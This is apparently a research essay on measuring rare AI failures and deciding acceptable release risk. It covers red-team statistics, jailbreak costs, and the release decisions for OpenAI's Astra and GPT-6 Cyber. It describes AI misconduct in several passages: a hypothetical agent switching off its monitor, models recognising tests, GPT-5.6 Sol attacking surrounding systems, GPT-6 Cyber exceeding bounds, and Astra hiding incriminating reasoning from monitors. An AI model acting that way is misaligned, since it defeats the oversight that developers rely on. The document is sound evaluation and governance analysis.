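By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 95 percent means that if the rate were higher than 3/n, the test would produce at least one failure at least 95 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95 percent chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

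For 1,000 random attacks without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3 percent. If people then made a million similar attempts, as many as 3,000 successes would still be consistent with the test result. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attacks without a success.

The same arithmetic applies to the model's own conduct. Suppose the maintenance agent switches off the monitor in one run out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 runs would miss this behavior 99 percent of the time, but at ten million runs a day the agent would switch off the monitor about 100 times a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers an even larger scale, in which more than a billion users run agents continuously and a one-in-a-billion failure can still happen many times.

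### An event is not yet a severe harm

An agent that switches off a monitor does severe harm only if something else also goes wrong, for example if an intruder is waiting or the agent goes on to damage an important system. At 100 such events a day, severe harm would occur about once every 274 years if one event in ten million led to it, and about once every three years if one in 100,000 did. The test measures how often the event occurs, so the developer needs another source for how often the event leads to severe harm.

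The same is true of jailbreaks. Many of the 3,000 people who might succeed would be curious or want to show that they could. The others would still have to carry out the rest of an attack. A model's failure rate per request can therefore be much higher than the acceptable rate of disasters. The developer then needs evidence about the later steps, which is usually weaker than the evidence about the model.

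It also matters whether the failures are related. Staff could probably contain 100 separate failures at 100 companies more easily than 100 failures with the same cause at one company on the same afternoon.

### How far a clean record should change our minds

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a model's rate of harmful answers is too high with the hypothesis that the rate is half that and acceptable. The table applies Kaur's formula to someone who first thinks the two equally likely and then sees a clean result on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

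| Rate that would be too high | Acceptable rate | Chance that the rate is too high, after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 49.9% |

A benchmark of this size provides good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, a clean result would be surprising enough to be informative, but at 1 in 100,000, both models would almost certainly pass.

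A test that better separates acceptable systems from unacceptable ones can help much more than a larger benchmark. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would break 90 percent of unacceptable systems and only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails to break a system, the chance that the system is unacceptable falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. At the rates in the table's second row, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to achieve the same reduction. But if the campaign would also break 90 percent of acceptable systems, its failure would not change the chance that the system is unacceptable.

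Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and developers rarely know the real figures for their own red teams. Developers could estimate them roughly by having the team attack both deliberately weakened and stronger safeguards, without telling the team which are which.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers had to deal with this arithmetic long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

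In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated at NASA how long it would take to test for very low failure rates. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

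Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the record of one program whose failure rate had fallen with each repair. If that trend continued, its engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less.

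A developer can use Bayesian reasoning to combine the test record with other knowledge, starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who knows nothing beforehand, and sees software run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the observer in their example must have believed before the test that the software had about a 46 percent chance of lasting that long, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

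Prior knowledge helps most when the remaining worry is a fairly high failure rate. Suppose experience with similar models makes a developer 90 percent confident that an agent fails in one run in a million, with a 10 percent chance that it fails in one in 1,000. After 10,000 clean trials, the chance of the higher rate is less than 1 in 100,000. If the higher rate is instead one in 100,000, the same trials lower its chance only from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

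One possible basis for the 90 percent is the company's record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which someone who knows only that a method has succeeded n times out of n should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models in a row, that gives only 86 percent for the sixth. Even this figure assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, but companies build new models to be more capable.

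### Where AI differs from flight control

An AI developer can run tests much faster than an aircraft manufacturer. If a chat exchange takes 10 seconds, 1,000 copies of a model could complete three million exchanges in about eight hours. Butler and Finelli allow for such exceptions. They calculate that a system with only one input a month, and a test time of a tenth of a second per input, would need an expected 16 days of testing to reach the same standard. But three million agent tasks of eight hours each would take 1,000 copies almost three years.

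When trials are easy to run, judging their results becomes the harder problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and that the main doubts had moved to the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. They also denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

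In large AI tests, the oracle is often another AI model. If it misses a quarter of failures at random, the rule of three becomes a rule of four, because the testers would see only three quarters of them. If it never recognizes a certain kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind. False alarms also add work. At one per 10,000 trials, a test of three million trials would leave the staff with 300 cases to check.

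Another option is to design a system that doesn't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, plant designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant with a stricter target needed separate protection. Similarly, AI developers who layer safeguards need less reliability from each one, as long as the layers don't fail together.

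### When the assumptions fail

Unlike the difficult weather and air traffic that a flight-control program may face, attackers look for a model's weaknesses. They choose the approaches that seem most likely to work, learn from each refusal, and can copy one another's successes. Once a jailbreak is published, attempts are no longer independent, so a million of them could include close to a million successes instead of 3,000.

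More random attacks would only tighten the bound on how often random attacks succeed. More attacks by skilled people who adapt to the model would help, but each trial is then a whole campaign. If ten independent teams each attacked the safeguards for 40 hours and all failed, the exact formula would give an upper bound of 26 percent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30 percent because it is less accurate with so few trials.) That would be an impressive result by current standards, but up to about a quarter of equally capable teams could still succeed.

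Tests can differ from real use even when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose a customer's security rules contradict each other in one job out of 10,000, and the maintenance agent switches off the monitor in half of those jobs but never in any others. At ten million jobs a day, the agent would switch off the monitor 500 times a day. If none of the test scenarios contains contradictory rules, the testers would never see this failure, however many trials they ran. More trials won't help much until the tests cover a wider range of scenarios, preferably samples of real work.

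Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reliability of ordinary software can vary greatly from one user to another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports how often prompts are estimated to cause severe overuse of computing resources in 12 language models. The estimates varied substantially with the set of reference prompts. A failure rate therefore means little unless the developer also describes where the prompts came from.

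When a model recognizes tests, its clean trials are no longer independent, because a million of them may all come from a single strategy the model adopts for tests. Kaur uses information theory to argue that, if they do, combining more results can't provide more information about the model's safety than the strategy itself does. Running more trials then adds almost nothing, so the developer needs more realistic tests instead.

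Even a sound test applies only to the version tested. A company may retrain the model or connect it to new tools, and users keep finding better ways to prompt it. A bad repair can also introduce a new fault of any size. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that confidence in a repaired program requires a long failure-free run after the repair. The count of clean trials for a patched classifier should therefore restart from zero, unless the developer can show that the patch changed nothing else.

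A company that repeats the tests after each change solves much of this problem. Buhl and colleagues suggest leaving some room for change in the original assessment. Their sample safety case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some additional training. Once the model's abilities exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

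### Forecasting failures that tests have not reached

Counting only passes and failures loses information, because two queries can both pass a test even though one was a thousand times more likely to get a harmful answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question might get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of the harmful answer the query's "elicitation probability". Testers can estimate it by asking repeatedly. For a particular answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text.

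Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score is. They extend the line to forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in a much larger set. They justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

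In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the riskiest 1 percent have at least a one-in-10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least one in 10⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of about one in 32,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 2,400.

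To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used small samples to represent testing and much larger ones to represent deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, they did so 72 percent of the time.

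The misses were probably very large. The average error in the wider set of forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If the 28 percent miss rate describes the same set, the forecasts that missed must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. This is an advantage because a forecast that is too low makes the model look safer than it is.

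Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same answer. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. In that experiment, the method's predictions of whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75 percent of the time.

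Jones and colleagues also forecast how the model itself would behave. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for different jobs and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of its highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points. This is fairly accurate, but choosing an answer to a question is different from acting on it in a real system.

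The method depends on several of the assumptions that fail in practice. The test queries and the deployment queries came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues think forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic because nobody has checked whether the line stays straight at that scale. A situation that no test query resembles would also have no effect on the ten highest scores.

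Several papers from 2026 estimate the probability of rare failures by sampling in ways that produce those failures more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It generates many harmful answers with a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of failure that the original is capable of, a few answers can receive enormous weights and the estimate may become useless, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort toward unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

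These methods reduce the number of samples a developer needs, which makes one-in-a-million rates easier to study. But they mostly estimate the risk from a given prompt, and the developer still has to know which prompts people will send. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" addresses this problem by replaying past conversations with the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the result as a checkable forecast, since a company can state the expected rate of misbehavior before release and compare it with the rate observed afterward.

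OpenAI registered predictions in advance for 20 kinds of undesirable behavior in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a method based on deliberately difficult prompts. During the simulation, the model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use. A second-hand summary, *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), reports that the median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5 and the worst errors were around tenfold.

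Tasks with tools remain the hardest to simulate, and like any sampling method, this one can miss behaviors that are rare relative to the sample size. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study used about 1.3 million conversations. If a behavior never appeared in that many independent samples, the rule of three would still allow up to about 23 cases a day at ten million conversations a day.

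## What counts as an acceptable level of risk

Even if a developer could measure its remaining risk exactly, someone would still have to decide whether that risk was acceptable. In the invented case of the novice and the biological weapon, releasing the model with safeguards raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 10 to 15 in 100,000. The decision to release it depends on whether an extra 5 in 100,000 is too much.

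A company could decide what level of risk is acceptable in at least four ways. It could set a fixed limit on the probability of a disaster or on the expected harm. It could keep adding safeguards until the benefit of the next one no longer justifies the burden of adding it. It could ask whether the release adds materially to the risk from models people can already use, or it could weigh the risk against the model's benefits.

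The table applies all four standards to the same guarded model. It assumes that every death would occur in one country of 70 million people, that better monitoring would halve the added risk for $50 million a year, that preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, and that the model's medical uses would save 20 lives a year.

| Standard | If an attack would kill 1,000 people | If an attack would kill 1 million people |
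|---|---|---|
| Added chance of an attack below 1 in 10 million a year | Fails | Fails |
| Added risk to each person below 1 in a million a year | Passes (1 in 1.4 billion) | Passes (1 in 1.4 million) |
| No further safeguard worth its cost | Passes | Fails until the company adds the monitoring |
| No material increase, with no rival on sale | Fails (from 10 to 15 in 100,000) | Fails (from 10 to 15 in 100,000) |
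| No material increase, with a poorly guarded rival on sale | Passes (from 55 to 56 in 100,000) | Passes (from 55 to 56 in 100,000) |
| Benefits greater than expected harm | Passes (20 lives saved, 0.05 lost) | Fails (20 lives saved, 50 lost) |

### Fixed limits from other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries set fixed limits on risk. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. American aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once per billion flight-hours.

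The novice's model easily meets the lower nuclear limit if an attack would kill 1,000 people, but its risk is 500 times the limit of 1 in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues used in their sample safety case. The results differ because the nuclear limit applies to a single person's chance of dying, while the other applies to the chance of a disaster. An individual limit is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. An attack that kills one person in 50 would kill 1.4 million people in a country of 70 million. If the yearly chance of that attack is 5 in 100,000, each person's yearly risk is 1 in a million, which is right at the edge of "broadly acceptable".

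*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, therefore proposed a separate criterion for large accidents. Under this criterion, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, or 20 in 100,000. The novice's model would pass that test too.

Aviation's limit is harder to apply to AI because it is a rate per hour of use. If 100 million people each used a model for an hour a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow more than 36 catastrophes a year.

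These figures can't simply be copied, then, but Koessler and colleagues give good reasons for having some limit. A company that fixes its limit in advance will find it harder to call whatever risk it estimates acceptable as a launch date approaches. A limit also gives the company a reason to act on its estimates and helps it spend safety money consistently across different risks. It doesn't require a particular safeguard, which matters because today's best safeguard may soon look poor.

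The main argument against a limit is that nobody can reliably tell whether a model meets it. Aircraft engineers have failure records for many parts, but for the novice, errors in three guesses could easily make an estimate of expected deaths seven times too high or too low. A company that must stay below a limit also has an incentive to choose optimistic guesses, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had done so.

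Airline passengers also choose to fly, whereas the victims of a biological attack would have had no say in the release of the model that helped the attacker. Koessler and colleagues list consent among their acceptance criteria, and American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The lack of consent is a reason to make any limit for AI stricter than limits for risks that people choose.

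Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then relying on those thresholds. This would help a company decide when a model needs safeguards, but not whether the safeguards are adequate. The novice's model has already crossed its capability threshold, and the company still has to decide whether 5 in 100,000 is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues would treat a risk limit as one of several considerations in that decision until estimates improve.

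In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, and Google and OpenAI have done so. xAI went a little further in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, which made release conditional on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

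xAI's limit is easy to check, but it limits answers instead of harm. The same answer rate would be far more dangerous in a model that knows more biology. It also depends on how hard the testers try. In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, Grok 4.5 gave harmful answers to 15 of 360 requests when nobody attacked it, which is below 1 in 20. An expert then produced 385 universal jailbreaks for it.

### Costs and benefits

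A regulator can also require companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this standard, a company has to add a safeguard unless its cost is out of proportion to the reduction in risk. In the table, the extra monitoring would prevent 0.025 expected deaths a year if an attack would kill 1,000 people. Preventing them is worth $250,000, so the company wouldn't have to spend $50 million on the monitoring. If an attack would kill a million people, the same monitoring would be worth $250 million, and the company would have to add it.

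AI developers can measure how much a safeguard helps more easily than they can measure the remaining risk. But even under this standard they must estimate the size of the risk, because the value of halving a risk depends on how large it was to begin with.

The drawbacks of safeguards are easier to measure. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new monitoring for research work uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

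Google's idea of proportionality comes closest to this standard. In its advice on protecting model weights from theft, Google recommends fairly moderate security for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because society can adapt and the harm stronger protection would do to innovation is "likely not warranted". For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stronger security despite that harm. The direction is sensible, but Google doesn't say how much innovation it would give up for a given reduction in risk, so nobody outside the company can check how it chose these security levels.

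A company could also meet this standard while running a very high risk, if no affordable safeguard would reduce it. British regulators guard against this by combining the duty to reduce risk with an upper limit that applies regardless of cost. That combination seems better than either rule alone, but the developers' frameworks lack the upper limit.

Anthropic's test includes the benefits to the world. In the table, the model's medical uses easily outweigh the harm if an attack would kill 1,000 people, but fall well short if it would kill a million. However, the company usually has options besides releasing the model today or never releasing it. Suppose a three-month delay would let it cut the added risk tenfold, but five people would die because the medical benefits arrived later. If an attack would kill a million people, the lower risk would prevent 45 expected deaths every year, so the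 company should wait. If an attack would kill 1,000, the lower risk would prevent about one expected death every 22 years, and waiting would do more harm than good.

Weighing benefits also hides who receives them. The patients the model helps may not be the people an attacker would kill, and the company's shareholders gain in either case. Koessler and colleagues point out that choosing an acceptance criterion can mean choosing between ethical principles such as utility, fairness and human rights, though people rarely make that choice explicit.

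### Which world to compare with

Google's baseline for its biological threshold is a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Both stay fixed as AI improves. But Google can also consider rival models when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, so it could find that a model crosses the threshold compared with a world without generative AI, yet accept the risk because of what rival models can already do.

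A good argument for counting rivals is that our safeguards prevent less harm when a poorly guarded rival is on sale. With that rival available, releasing our model would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 55 in 100,000 to 60 without safeguards, or to 56 with them. The safeguards would lower the chance by 4 in 100,000, compared with 45 if the rival didn't exist. The company would pay the same costs and obstruct the same legitimate biologists for less than a tenth of the protection. Google makes this argument about some of its safeguards, which it expects to protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

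But the rival can use the same argument. If both companies sell unguarded models, each can truthfully say that adding safeguards would lower the chance only from 60 to about 55 in 100,000, because attackers would switch to the other model. If both added safeguards, the chance might fall to about 15. Each company would leave most of that 45 in 100,000 difference out of its assessment, even though they cause it together.

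A moving baseline also lets small increases accumulate. Suppose companies treat a release as immaterial if it raises the yearly chance of an attack by no more than a tenth. Starting from 10 in 100,000, 20 releases that each raised the chance by a tenth would bring it to about 67 in 100,000. Every release would have passed, even though the result is more than the 60 that our model would have caused with no safeguards.

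OpenAI limits this effect somewhat by setting conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

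These conditions prevent OpenAI from matching the worst company, but its minimum standard still depends on what that company does. In FAR.AI's test, finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons cost an estimated $102 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could weaken its chemical safeguards a great deal and still be more protective than xAI, so preventing that would depend mostly on the condition on overall risk.

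OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence the group's judgment without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

A company that counts rivals when it estimates risk should also count them when it estimates benefits. If researchers can already get most of the same medical help from another model, the new release will save fewer than 20 lives a year. And if the rival repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model, our model's contribution could rise from 1 in 100,000 back to 5 in 100,000, and a verdict based on the lower figure would no longer hold.

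Aviation regulators kept small risks from adding up to too much by setting a total first. They aimed for no more than one catastrophic accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident and divided the total equally among them, which limited each to one per billion flight-hours. An AI regulator with usable estimates could divide a yearly total among releases in the same way. One company can't do this alone, because it doesn't control what the others release. But it could at least publish how much each release increases risk compared with rival models and compared with a fixed year, so that readers could see the total growing.

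### Releasing a model rated Critical

In 2026, OpenAI had to decide what level of risk was acceptable for a new class of model. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI had to stop development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

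On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. Separately, it had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI rated the model Critical, reported that it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It began the release on September 3.

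OpenAI therefore halted part of its development, but whether this satisfied the 2025 framework is debatable. In its favor, OpenAI hadn't formally rated Astra Critical before September 1, and by then it had described new requirements for isolation, monitoring and encryption. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach the Critical level, and the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached it. OpenAI published the measures it had taken but no general standard for deciding whether such measures are enough.

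OpenAI believes Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the same test it uses one level down. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that this phrase, in the 2025 text, would fit any level of dangerous capability.

The published justification covers two routes to harm, a malicious user and a model that attacks something on its own. For malicious users, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers, account-level detection and restricted access add protection. For unauthorized attacks by the model, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests where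 it was told to develop exploits, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes the internal Safeguards Report and names the catastrophes the company had in mind for cyber misuse. They are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI does not appear to have published an estimate of how likely any of these remains after release.

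Most of the published evidence compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is useful, but to reduce risk, the safeguards have to improve faster than the model becomes more dangerous. The share of jailbreak attempts that got past the model itself fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, nearly fivefold. If a successful jailbreak of Astra were ten times as harmful as one of GPT-5.6 Sol, the risk from those attempts would still have about doubled. Nobody has measured how the harm from the two compares. The closest evidence is that Astra broke 10 of 22 targets in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, attackers had designed the fixed jailbreak prompts to beat earlier models, which probably makes GPT-5.6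 Sol look worse by comparison.

OpenAI disclosed several weaknesses. It accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist and aims to make them slow and difficult to find. Its monitoring for unauthorized actions can miss them or react too late. For one kind of request from software developers, the monitoring can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which leaves the monitors with less evidence. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

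For advanced work, the justification relies on who has access. OpenAI tested how often Astra completes requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. Astra did so 2.4 percent of the time with ordinary access and 92 percent of the time with Daybreak Blue, an access program for defenders. OpenAI still blocks most other offensive requests from these users, but for this kind of work the justification now depends largely on the users being trustworthy instead of on the model refusing.

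OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. On November 5, it released the model, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. The Singaporean news outlet CNA reported that access would widen within weeks to all approved customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for advanced, authorized security work. OpenAI also monitors the model for misaligned behavior and restricts high-risk tools to approved network addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* In a test similar to Astra's, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93 percent of the time without its deployment safety prompts, up from 94.49 percent for the previous version. At that rate, it would still go out of bounds about 70 times in 100,000 such runs.

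The case for this release depends heavily on its benefits. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company has sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. This work protects people if the maintainers repair the flaws in time, but it endangers them if attackers exploit the flaws first. Benefits aren't part of OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize," but they seem to have influenced who could use the model and for what.

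### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

For each large-scale risk, a signatory has to define measurable tiers, based on capabilities and optionally on propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory may use another criterion. It has to explain and justify how it will use these criteria to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to take suitable measures first, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

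Signatories must also include a safety margin to allow for error, and the Code lists three sources of error it must cover. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may have missed something, and people may get around the safeguards or switch them off. Google's list of factors for misuse overlaps with much of this list.

A margin for error can change whether the novice's model is acceptable. Suppose the company would accept an increase of up to 10 in 100,000 a year and estimates an increase of 5. If the true figure could be seven times the estimate, it might be 35, well over the limit. To allow for an error of that size, the company would have to bring its estimate below about 1.4.

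OpenAI already uses a kind of margin when it measures capability. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, below the experts' 80 percent. But it had refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as correct. The result was 90 percent, which contributed to the decision to treat the model as High for biology. To apply a similar margin to safeguards, OpenAI would have to state how much remaining risk it would accept and show that the risk stays below that level even if its tests missed much of it.

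The rule about an unreached tier is a problem for Astra because the 2025 Preparedness Framework has no tier above Critical. Unless OpenAI has defined a higher tier elsewhere, it needs a new one or a different criterion for cyberattack.

The Code lets each company set its own acceptable level of risk, but the company must justify it. Companies must also judge overall risk, which should stop them from approving a model whose separate risks are each tolerable but too large together. The Code doesn't require companies to add the risks other companies have accepted to their own, so if 20 signatories each made one of the 20 small increases, all 20 could still pass.

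## Who checks the judgement and what overturns it

Under both the EU's Code and the companies' own frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It earns money if it accepts the risk and may fall behind its rivals if it doesn't. With those incentives, even careful people can talk themselves into a convenient answer, especially when the standard is as loose as "sufficiently minimize".

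### Who decides

The table shows who makes the decision at each company, and what information they and the public receive.

| Company | Who decides | What they see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | An internal governance body | The residual risk assessment and the safety case | Model cards and summaries of tests |
| OpenAI | Its leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with the group's advice | System cards that summarize those reports |
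| Anthropic | Its executives, overseen by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The full Risk Report and internal reviews of it | The Risk Report with some passages redacted |

OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can overrule the leadership. The members of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that since April the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review when the August report came out, and thezvi thinks it should request one next time. Anthropic has promised only to "work towards a practice of" public external review, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

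Employees are another check. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy or ask informally whether something counts as one, and the company prohibits retaliation. In October 2024, Anthropic itself disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, and its new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Outsiders know about these breaches only because Anthropic disclosed them, but the company also found them, judged their seriousness and changed the rule itself.

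A more important change came in May 2026, when Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but finds that they don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says it made the change because the new wording better tracks the threat it worries about. That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient for Anthropic. thezvi would set a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to cross it.

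For the August report, Anthropic also gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The 24-minute review called the draft largely faithful but criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. As a Claude model, Mythos 5 is about the least independent reviewer possible for a report on Claude models, but its broad access let it make specific criticisms. Outside reviewers are more independent but usually have less access to internal material.

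### METR's review of the section on automated research

In March 2026, the independent evaluator METR began its official review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February Risk Report. The section addresses the risk that AI could speed up technical fields, above all AI research itself, so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries or that people lose control of the results. Anthropic rated this risk "very low", arguing that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in key fields. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields.

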